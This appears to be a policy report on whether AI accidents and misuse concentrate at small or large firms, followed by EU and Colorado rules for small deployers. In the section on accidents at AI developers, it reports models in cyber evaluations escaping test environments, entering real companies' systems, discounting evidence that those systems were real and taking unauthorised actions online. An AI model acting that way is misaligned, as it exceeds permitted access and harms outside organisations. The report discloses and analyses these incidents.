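A thousand micro firms of five people each have 5,000 staff in total, the same as the insurer. Suppose each micro firm uses one AI system, which has a 5% chance of failing seriously in a year, and a failure does $10,000 of harm. The insurer uses 40 systems. Each has a 2% chance of failing seriously because someone reviews it, but a failure does $500,000 of harm because it affects many more people. The expected annual harm is then 1,000 × 5% × $10,000 = $500,000 for the micro firms and 40 × 2% × $500,000 = $400,000 for the insurer.

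These figures are invented, and changing just one of them can reverse the result.

| Change to the assumptions | Micro firms | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Micro firms' systems fail as rarely as the insurer's (2%) | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| The insurer stops each failure early, at $100,000 of harm | $500,000 | $80,000 |
| The insurer's failures run for months and do $5 million of harm each | $500,000 | $4,000,000 |
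| There are 71 micro firms instead of 1,000 | $35,500 | $400,000 |

The last row is closer to the real economy. Britain has about 71 micro businesses using AI for every large one, or about 300 if sole traders count too. The expected harm from 300 small firms would be $150,000.

The harm per failure matters most because we know least about it. Statistical offices count firms fairly well, and a badly run firm might be two to five times as likely to have a failure as a well-run one. But one failure can do thousands of times as much harm as another, depending largely on how many people it reaches before someone stops it.

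Suppose a fault spoils one document in 500. The insurer summarises about 12,000 reports each working day, so it would produce 24 bad summaries a day. A micro firm that handles 20 documents a day would produce one bad document every five weeks. If the insurer notices within a week, the fault spoils 120 summaries. If none of the thousand micro firms notices for a year, the fault spoils 10,000 documents between them. If the insurer also took a year to notice, it would produce 6,000 bad summaries, so most of the difference comes from how quickly someone notices.

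The harm from one bad document has little to do with the size of the firm. A pharmacy with five staff can do more damage with a single wrong dose than a supermarket chain can with a thousand bad advertisements. Firms of any size also find it hard to predict where a system will go wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities as "jagged", meaning that a system can do well on hard tasks and fail on some that look easier. A firm that has seen AI draft a good contract may trust it to count the items in a delivery photograph, and the count may be wrong.

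### Who appears in the incident databases?

Researchers check such guesses against real accidents mostly by using databases built from news reports. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them into incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news automatically and uses AI models to classify it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined these two with a third collection and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The incidents include deliberate misuse as well as accidents.

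Famous companies top the list of deployers with the most incidents in the AI Incident Database. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports 39 incidents for Tesla and 36 for Facebook, about 6% each. The database uses "deployer" loosely. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that in one incident it listed the hackers who exploited Meta's AI system as deployers, alongside Meta. They used an AI model to identify the providers and deployers again from the underlying articles, and checked its answers against a person's.

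Only 2,230 of the 9,001 incidents involved a company registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. The researchers could compare 1,901 of these with the companies' filings. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the 1,901, or about 16% of all 9,001 incidents.

Some of the 6,771 incidents with no registered company involved OpenAI, TikTok and Anthropic, which are not small firms. OpenAI has more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Thousands of small businesses could also be involved, but these figures don't show how many are.

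Accidents at small firms are likely to be missing from AI incident databases. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes the stages an accident must pass through to be included. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and tell somebody who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident.

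When a car with driver assistance crashes, there are police, witnesses and possibly camera footage. When the clinic's software drops an allergy, the patient may have a reaction weeks later, and everyone may assume the doctor forgot to ask. Differences at each stage multiply. If a famous company's accident had a 90% chance of passing each of the first five stages and a small firm's had a 50% chance, then 59% of the famous company's accidents would reach the database and only 3% of the small firm's.

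The OECD's monitor may also count a famous company's accident more than once. It groups articles published within four days of each other, so it may record a lawsuit filed months later as a new incident. Small firms' accidents are less likely to be counted twice because the press seldom covers them at all.

Companies rarely report their own AI incidents. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, the company responsible reported the incident in its filings in only 33 of the 1,901 cases. The filings had mentioned the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where the company had provided the AI system, but in only 24% where it had deployed someone else's. These are listed companies, which have lawyers and must answer to investors. A small clinic has far less reason to publish its mistakes, and may be even less aware that they could happen.

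Even a complete list of incidents would be a poor measure of harm, because some entries summarise very many cases. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in 2025 where chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database, which together covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw accident counts mix up the reporting rate, the amount of AI use, and the rate of harm per use. They recommend estimating harm and use separately, and giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred. An estimate of the harm from AI accidents at small firms would probably fail that test today.

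### What workplace deaths suggest

Deaths at work are much better documented than AI accidents, and researchers have compared them by size of business. *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), written for the research organisation RAND, studied American deaths per 100,000 workers between 1992 and 2001. It separated the size of the establishment, a single site such as one shop, from the size of the firm, which may own many sites.

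The smallest sites had the highest death rates, and among firms of the same size, the risk fell steadily as sites got larger. Among sites of the same size, firm size made little difference overall, but it did matter at the smallest ones. According to Insurance Journal (2006), sites with fewer than 20 workers had death rates two to five times as high if they belonged to firms with 20 to 999 employees rather than to smaller or larger firms.

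The Los Angeles Times' *Safety Seen in Small Numbers* explains that a chain of three restaurants with 15 workers each would tend to be less safe than one restaurant with 45. Large firms can pay for safety departments, and the owner of a single restaurant can watch the kitchen. A growing chain may have too many sites for the owner to watch and too little money for specialists. Nelson told the newspaper that the complexities of management can overshadow safety when a small business expands and adds locations.

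The same could happen with AI at a company that owns 15 clinics of 20 staff each. Head office would choose the note-taking software, so a doctor who distrusted it might not be able to switch it off. With 300 staff, the company might not yet employ anyone to compare the notes from different clinics. DSIT found a lower rate of human involvement at mid-sized firms, which is consistent with this.

RAND's data are more than 20 years old and record physical danger. An owner can see that a worker is on a ladder without a harness, but can't see that a fact is missing from a document. Small firms may therefore lose some of the protection they get from having the owner nearby.

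Part of the extra risk at small workplaces comes from the kind of work they do. *Small Businesses with High Fatality Rates* notes that death rates are often higher in industries dominated by small workplaces, and that the European Union has a similar pattern. Roofing firms, for example, are usually small, but the work would be dangerous at a large firm too. Mendeloff and colleagues also found higher death rates outside metropolitan areas, which could reflect the industries there or the distance from a hospital.

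Small firms seem to do less about hazards. *Hazard Abatement as a Function of Firm Size*, based on a survey of 2,000 members of an American small business federation, found that larger firms and firms in riskier industries were more likely to act on hazards. Yet small firms with only one site have low death rates, perhaps because the owner's presence makes up for missing procedures. An owner's presence could also make up for the lack of a written AI policy, as long as the owner can recognise a bad result.

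RAND studied deaths because it believed that businesses, especially small ones, were more likely to leave out less serious injuries. If four in every hundred workers were injured each year in small and large firms alike, but large firms reported every injury and small firms only half, official figures would make small firms look twice as safe. Deaths are much harder to leave out. Most AI accidents are more like minor injuries, so counting them by firm size would have the same bias.

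### When many small firms fail together

A worker's fall from a ladder in one shop doesn't make falls in other shops more likely that day, but two clinics that use the same note-taking software may start omitting allergies from patient records at the same moment. The expected number of failures can be the same in both cases, but the worst year has many more failures when they happen together.

Suppose a thousand clinics each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a year. On average, ten will fail each year, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the number is usually close to ten and rarely goes above 20. If all the clinics depend on one model and fail only when it does, none fail in 99 years out of 100, and all thousand fail in the other year.

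Most real cases lie between these extremes. If n firms each have a chance p of failing, and any two firms' failures have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

The standard deviation measures how far a year typically lies from the average. For the thousand clinics it is about 3 when ρ is 0 and about 32 when ρ is 0.1. Even a weak link between many small firms therefore makes very bad years much more likely.

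A shared risk is also hard to see in advance. If the thousand clinics fail only together, there is a 95% chance that none will fail in five years. If they failed independently, there would be about 50 failures over the same period, enough for people to learn from.

Computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same system. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a mathematical model of hiring in which firms can choose worse candidates overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own method. When firms use different methods, a good applicant whom one firm overlooks can still get a job at another.

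Ordinary software has already failed at many organizations at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many machines had to be repaired by hand. On such a day, a small firm with no IT staff needs its contractor at the same time as the contractor's other customers do. If a contractor served 50 clinics and could repair five a day, the last ones would wait two weeks.

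Those crashes were obvious, but an allergy missing from a patient's notes can go unnoticed. If a thousand clinics like the one with 20 staff used the faulty note-taking software, it would leave out about 60 allergies a year at each clinic, or 60,000 in total. Most of the omissions would do no harm, because the doctor would remember the allergy or the patient would never be offered the drug. But the clinics would together produce 30 million notes, ten times the insurer's volume of summaries, and nobody would have the job of comparing them.

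Sharing a supplier also has advantages, because one repair fixes the fault for everyone and a product with thousands of customers is probably better than what each clinic could build for itself. Expected harm may therefore fall as small firms move to the same few suppliers, even though the worst possible accident grows.

### Accidents at the AI developers

In 2026 a shared supplier was behind accidents at some of the largest AI companies. Developers test how well their models can attack computer systems by giving them exercises against fictional companies, and several developers used exercises from a contractor, Irregular. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and some of the models got into the systems of real companies.

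Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first of its cases in July. In August, Meta reported that one of its models had entered another organisation's systems and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). Google confirmed three cases in September. Irregular said these came from the same security issues as the incidents at other developers (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

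These companies employ many of the people who understand AI best, yet they took months to notice the cases. Google's cases happened in May, and Irregular told the developers in late July. Anthropic found three cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test environment and enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

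A large company can look for accidents on a scale that no small firm could. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had entered outside systems, or about one in 23,500. By the time it published, it had reached two of the three organisations in the July cases, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The search missed some runs that also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

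In July Anthropic described these accidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It later concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, discounting strong evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly to finish the task. In a simulated version of one case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

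The difference matters for small firms because a developer can correct an internet setting in one place, but a tendency to ignore warning signs could appear wherever customers use the model. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use because the models were instructed to carry out an attack and ran without the safeguards in the products it sells.

One such accident happened after testers had given the model internet access on purpose, rather than leaving a connection open by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

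We know of these cases because the developers and testers disclosed them, so they are not evidence that developers have more accidents than other firms. But they show that expertise is not enough when nobody checks the right records. The harm also fell on outside companies that had no part in the tests, so counting accidents by the victim's size would give different results from counting them by the size of the firm responsible.

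### Small firms or large ones?

Some argue that small firms are the weak point because few of them have policies, training or plans for failure. Others see large firms as the main danger because they run more AI systems and put more people's records through each one.

In the American adoption figures, firms with 250 or more employees that use AI employ about 3.75 times as many workers in total as adopters with fewer than 50. If AI did the same harm per worker at small and large firms, large firms would cause 3.75 times as much harm. But small firms may use AI more heavily, since the smallest adopters in the ONS survey were about twice as likely as large ones to report extensive use. If that means twice as much use per worker, small firms would have to do roughly twice as much harm per use to match the large firms' total.

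It is quite possible that small firms are twice as careless with AI as large ones, since death rates at small workplaces varied more than twofold depending on who owned them. But the evidence that they are is thin, as DSIT found human involvement equally common at micro and large businesses. Large firms have more to lose from a scandal, though they can make the same mistake many more times before anyone stops it. For now, large firms seem more likely to cause most of the harm, and middle-sized firms that run many small sites are perhaps the worst for their size. The balance could shift if small firms start to run AI agents, since few of them could afford the live monitoring that agents need.

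Neither argument fully accounts for supplier faults. If a software fault causes a thousand clinics to lose 60,000 allergy records, an investigator could record a thousand accidents at small firms or one at the software supplier, which might itself have only 30 staff.

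## Where will AI misuse concentrate?

Much of the AI misuse that providers described in 2026 came from outsiders with ordinary accounts or from sham firms, and it would continue regardless of which honest firms adopted AI. Misuse by a firm's own staff depends on the firm adopting AI, and attacks that turn a firm's AI tools against it mostly do too. Large firms probably have more of both. Small firms report fewer breaches than large ones, but they are also less likely to notice them.

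### Four places where misuse can start

An accident can happen at any firm that uses AI, but misuse also requires someone who wants to do harm, and that person may not work for a firm that uses AI. The examples below involve the insurer and the clinic.

| Who misuses AI | Example | Does it depend on which firms adopt AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with ordinary accounts | A claimant generates a false medical report and sends it to the insurer | No |
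| Employees of adopting firms | A receptionist uses the clinic's software to invent invoices | Yes |
| Sham firms | A clinic with no patients bills the insurer for consultations that AI made up | No, because fraudsters can buy AI whatever honest firms do |
| Intruders who take over a firm's AI | A thief uses the insurer's claims assistant to search customers' files | Mostly |

If the insurer stopped using AI, it would still receive the false report and the sham clinic's bills. It might pay more of them, because it would no longer have its AI fraud detector.

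Large adopters employ far more people in total than small ones, so they have more staff who could misuse their AI. But the insurer can have one person approve an invoice and another pay it, while at the clinic the same person may do both. A dishonest employee may therefore find fraud easier at the clinic, even if more dishonest employees work at insurers. There is little evidence on whether misuse is more common at large or small firms. Firms often deal with dishonest staff privately, and a false invoice looks the same in the accounts whether or not AI wrote it.

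Intruders have more to gain from taking over an AI tool that can reach a firm's systems than a chatbot that knows nothing about the business. Large firms more often connect AI to their own systems, so they have more tools worth attacking. Even a firm that has never adopted AI can be exposed to misuse, though. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises a Google report in which an intruder entered a victim's cloud account, switched on AI services there and tried to get more computing power for them.

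### Who the abusers were

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The abusers included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda bodies and politically motivated individuals. Some operations needed very few people. One subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a phone surveillance system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service.

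Sham firms also get a lot done with few staff. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although AI ran about three in four of the profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, these profiles produced about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 people. If one person can write 500 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 340 people working every day to write them by hand. A business survey would probably have counted the studio as an extensive user of AI, but might not have revealed the fraud.

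Other fraudsters operate much like an ordinary company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency and probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. It had separate teams for finding targets, receiving them and supervising staff, and it used ChatGPT for accounts, daily reports and translation between managers and workers. Another network invented at least six law firms that offered to recover money for fraud victims.

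People who work for a sham organisation may not know it is a sham. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Russian operatives set up a research centre in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently did their research in good faith. Training those employees to oversee AI would have achieved very little, because the people in charge wanted the deception.

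Genuine companies can also misuse AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one set of accounts whose users were probably employees of a private Chinese technology company. They wrote social media posts under false identities for provincial government clients, a service their employer had sold.

Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to copy its models. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers of doing the same to Claude, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the direct harm is to its own business, so these cases differ from fraud or spying. But they suggest that a large company with many AI experts may misuse AI as a matter of policy.

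Anthropic finds abusers through automated detection tools, its enforcement team, partners who share intelligence, and public information, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. A separate Anthropic analysis reports that the company's investigators and automated safeguards identified 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. One discovery can lead to a much larger one. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-written social media posts uncovered a sham institute that claimed to be an Israeli community of experts.

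These accounts are a poor guide to how common each kind of abuser is. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical. Providers can also only describe the people they caught, and a careful criminal who writes a few false invoices a month is much harder to catch than a studio that sends 170,000 messages a day. Employees who misuse a firm's AI may therefore be more common than these reports suggest.

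### Victims by size

The best figures on victims cover all cyber attacks, whether or not the attackers used AI. They come from the same DSIT survey of British businesses that measured training and incident plans.

| In the past 12 months | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified a breach or attack | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Was the victim of a cyber crime | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |

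Large businesses have the highest rates of identified breaches and attacks but make up a tiny share of the victims. On the rough counts of British businesses used earlier, about 95% of those that identified a breach or attack had fewer than 50 employees, and about 1% had 250 or more. Phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving away information or access, was by far the most common attack.

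The survey counts only the breaches that businesses identified and were willing to report. Large businesses probably miss fewer, because they train staff more often and are more likely to employ specialists. If 90% of the large businesses that had a breach noticed it, but only half of the micro businesses that had one did, the true rates would be about 77% for large businesses and 84% for micro ones, reversing the order. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but even a smaller gap between them could remove most of the difference in the table.

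Larger firms also give attackers more ways in. A business with 300 staff has about 75 times as many inboxes as one with four, so it very likely receives more phishing messages. But small businesses report far more breaches per employee than large ones.

Ransomware is harder to miss, because the criminals have to contact their victims to get paid. In Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, ransomware featured in 88% of breaches at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees and 39% at larger ones.

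These are shares of known breaches, so they don't mean that a small firm is twice as likely to suffer ransomware. Small firms may miss the quieter breaches. If a small firm and a large one each had four quiet data thefts and four ransomware attacks, and the small firm noticed only the ransomware while the large firm noticed everything, ransomware would make up 100% of the small firm's known breaches and 50% of the large firm's. Ransomware is also rare in any single year. Only 1% of British businesses reported an attack in the latest survey, down from 3% in each of the previous two.

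Most victims lose little money. The median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was zero. The costliest 5% of these breaches cost micro and small businesses at least £4,000 and larger ones at least £10,000, though a small firm would be hurt more by the £4,000. DSIT acknowledges that a survey of this size tends to miss very rare disasters.

### Will AI make small firms better targets?

Criminals have often ignored small firms because attacking them took too much work for the money. Suppose each attempt takes $5,000 of skilled labour and one in 20 succeeds. The attacks are profitable only if each success brings in more than $100,000. If AI cuts the labour to $500 per attempt, that threshold falls to $10,000, which a small clinic could pay. Small firms could therefore become worth attacking even if they adopt no AI themselves.

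Anthropic's evidence fits this reasoning. It includes cases of individuals who kept up campaigns against many victims at once, which a year earlier would have taken a team of specialists. Attacks have also become faster. According to Mitchell, Google found a case in which attackers went from breaking into a cloud system to stealing passwords on a large scale in less than six hours. If that happened at the clinic after the staff had gone home, the attackers would have the passwords before anyone came back.

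The British figures show no such rise so far. The share of businesses that suffered a cyber crime went from 22% to 20% to 19% over the last three surveys. But DSIT's interviews ended in December 2025, the month Anthropic's cases begin, so the next survey will be a better test. Some of the people DSIT interviewed in depth already thought that phishing had become easier for attackers and that they were seeing more of it.

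Small firms can also lose their data through a supplier. Anthropic describes an intruder who broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and another who took data from thousands of organisations in the same way. If the clinic's note-taking vendor were breached, criminals could get the clinic's patient records even if nobody at the clinic made a mistake. The clinic wouldn't know to report the breach in a survey until the vendor told it.

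### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, and used one of the company's own AI tools during the attack. It took five months, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the company's incident report.

In June, an engineer on the team that looks after Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a tool that contained malicious software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September, they posed as an employer and approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, they gave him a test that infected his computer.

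On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they began to empty the wallets. They took 233 million units of one currency within four minutes and kept withdrawing funds for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). By 3 November about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses. The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies it.

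Binance had security staff and caught the first infection. It says it stopped 57 other threats with suspected links to North Korea in 2026. If all 57 were serious attempts, it stopped more than 98% of such attacks and still lost billions. A company that holds this much money attracts attackers willing to spend months on it, a threat small firms don't face.

It is less clear how much the AI tool mattered. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element of the attack. The thieves might well have reached the two developers without it. Still, a firm that gives an AI tool access to its systems also gives that access to anyone who takes over the tool. Someone checking what the tool was doing, and for whom, would have had nine days between its use and the theft to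 stop the attack.

Segal also points out that an employee in this position may keep quiet because reporting the infection means admitting to a job search. He doesn't know whether that happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. Segal sells a product for spotting suspicious behaviour in video calls, but this advice costs nothing to follow and would suit a firm of any size. The promise may matter even more at a very small firm, where the employee would have to confess directly to the owner.

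### Who notices first

Providers often see misuse before anyone else because they can compare many accounts. In the dating case, each conversation looked like ordinary role-play with a chatbot, and no single one showed the deception or how the studio made money. Investigators found the fraud only by examining the whole network.

A deployer cannot see what an outsider does with an ordinary account. It may see the result, such as a false medical report, but often can't tell that AI produced it. The people who run a sham firm know about the misuse but won't report it. Banks, app stores and victims may notice something wrong, but usually only after victims have lost some money.

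Deployers are better placed than AI providers to spot misuse by their own staff. If a clinic receptionist asks an AI to write an invoice for a visit that never happened, the request looks to the provider like thousands of honest ones. Only someone at the clinic could know that the patient never came, and that person would have to compare the invoices with the appointment book.

When an intruder uses a firm's AI, the firm or its AI provider could notice, but neither may do so quickly. Anthropic found that one attacker used AI access stolen from a victim for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The victim might have spotted the extra use in its bills or logs if somebody had been reading them. According to Mitchell, Google found that the average price of stolen AI accounts on criminal markets had more than doubled in 2026.

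Detecting misuse doesn't always stop it. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that gave access to Claude to researchers in countries where Anthropic does not operate, including for work that could make a virus more dangerous. The operator was back within days.

Anyone can run an openly released model on their own computer, where the provider can't see how it is used. The surveillance system in Mali runs this way, so it kept working after Anthropic banned its builder. In a similar case, OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

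Providers' view of misuse is also limited by privacy commitments, since some promise certain customers not to keep their prompts and answers. The clinic would have good reason to want this, because its notes contain medical records. But the service that Anthropic banned had used the same kind of arrangement to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic now argues that, for advanced biological work, providers need to keep some data and check who the user is. Applying that policy to every customer would expose the records of many honest clinics in order to catch a few abusers.

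Resale is a further difficulty because many users can look like one to the provider. Anthropic found a single account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was writing a grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox. Customers may also not know whose model they are using. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as its own model's. A customer who found a fault would have reported it to Moonshot rather than Anthropic.

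## What do AI laws ask of small adopters?

A 15-person recruitment agency that uses AI to rank job applicants will soon have nearly the same duties as a large employer under the European Union's AI Act and Colorado's new law. In California, it probably falls below the thresholds in the state's main rules on automated decisions. Laws with thresholds based on computing power apply only to companies that train AI models, so they do not cover the agency.

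Suppose the agency earns $3 million a year and fills 300 vacancies, each with 60 applicants. It buys ranking software from a vendor. The software scores all 60, recruiters read the top 12 applications, and the client receives the best six. Over a year, the agency turns down 16,200 of its 18,000 applicants, and its recruiters never read 14,400 of the applications.

### The EU's rules for deployers

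Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A listed system can avoid this classification if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, as software that scores applicants does.

Article 26 therefore covers the agency as a deployer, so it must appoint a trained overseer, keep logs and suspend the ranker if it seems to present a risk. The article also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, make sure their input data suits the system's purpose, and tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. If a recruiter pasted in a three-year-old job description, the ranker would score applicants for the wrong job, and the agency would be at fault. Under Article 86, applicants seriously affected by a decision can ask the agency to explain the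 system's role in it.

None of these duties depends on the deployer's size. A firm has to keep only the logs it controls, so the agency has less to do if the vendor stores them. Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. The insurer with 5,000 staff already has to follow those rules, so the duty would add little to its work.

The agency does avoid one demanding task, which is assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, that duty falls on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary recruitment agency with 15,000 staff would not have to do the assessment either.

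### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Late standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. Providers that follow official technical standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

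*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Omnibus gave firms more time but changed little of substance. For the agency this is mostly right, because the Omnibus did not amend Article 26. Most of its help for small firms goes to providers. Small providers may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Small and medium-sized providers with no partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of their quality management, which previously only micro providers could do.

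Small deployers do have a lower limit on fines. The maximum fine for breaking Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. If the agency's turnover were €3 million, it could be fined at most €90,000, while a company with a turnover of €1.5 billion could be fined up to €45 million.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty on every provider and deployer. Since February 2025 they had been required to do their best to ensure that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they must take measures to help staff develop that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. The preamble justifies the change partly by the burden on smaller enterprises, but the change applies to firms of every size. Article 26 still sets a stricter requirement for high-risk systems, which must have a competent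 and trained overseer.

Two other provisions could matter more to the agency than any of the easings. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. The relevant date is when the first copy went on sale, so the agency could sign up in 2029 for a ranker first sold in 2026 and have none of the Article 26 duties. Those duties would begin if the vendor significantly changed the design, and the agency might not hear about the change. Vendors often replace the AI model inside a product, so much will depend on whether regulators treat that as a significant change.

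The other provision, Article 25, treats anyone who changes the purpose of a general system, so that it becomes high-risk, as the provider of that system. A 15-person agency may well paste applications into a general chatbot instead of using a specialist product. It might then have to manage the system's risks, write its technical documentation and show that it meets the Act's requirements, which is work for a software company. The chatbot's maker would have to help by providing documents, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough to meet that condition, and the agency would still have the same duties.

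An adviser who helps deployers prepare for the Act wrote for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that many wrongly believe compliance with Article 26 is the vendor's job.

### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees from its heaviest duties, which were to run a risk-management programme, complete impact assessments and publish a statement about their AI. To qualify, they would have had to use the system as the developer intended, avoid training it on their own data, and pass on the developer's impact assessment. The law never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

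The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 and binds organisations of any size, including non-profits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, lawmakers also replaced the broad governance duties with narrower ones on notice, record-keeping and human review. Deployers with 50 or more employees gain the most from this change. The agency gains little, since the old law would have exempted it from the broad duties anyway.

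The law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. Ranking counts as material influence, and the agency's ranker determines which applications a person reads. The agency's choice not to send an application to the client would probably be a decision under the law.

The agency would first have to tell applicants that it uses such software, and a prominent notice on its website could be enough. Its duties after a rejection are harder. It has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in plain language, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report on the law (葉, 2026). It must also tell the applicant how to ask for more information or for a meaningful human review. Applicants can have wrong personal data corrected, although Zweifel-Keegan notes that this right doesn't cover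 scores, predictions or opinions.

If all its applicants were in Colorado, the agency would owe 16,200 explanations a year, or about 65 every working day. Software could write and send most of them, but people would have to do the reviews. If one rejected applicant in 50 asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the agency would spend 81 hours a year on them, about two weeks of one person's time.

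Lawyers disagree about which applicants the law covers. The law firm Littler says it excludes independent contractors and people who don't live in Colorado. Proskauer, another law firm, says it also covers anyone under consideration for an opportunity in the state. Proskauer quotes wording to that effect, so its reading looks safer. An agency that fills remote jobs would probably find it simplest to send the explanation to everyone.

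The agency cannot pay the vendor to carry all the legal risk. In a discrimination case under state law, developer and deployer share liability according to fault, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. The law also voids any contract clause that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of the software, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Applicants cannot sue under the new law itself. The attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 firms have 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated.

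The detailed rules were still in draft in late October. The attorney general's office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise was not binding and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. The Chamber also complained that the office had not estimated the cost of compliance, which is a reasonable complaint on behalf of a firm with 15 staff. Consumer groups, including the EPIC privacy centre, have asked for stronger rules.

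### California and New York City

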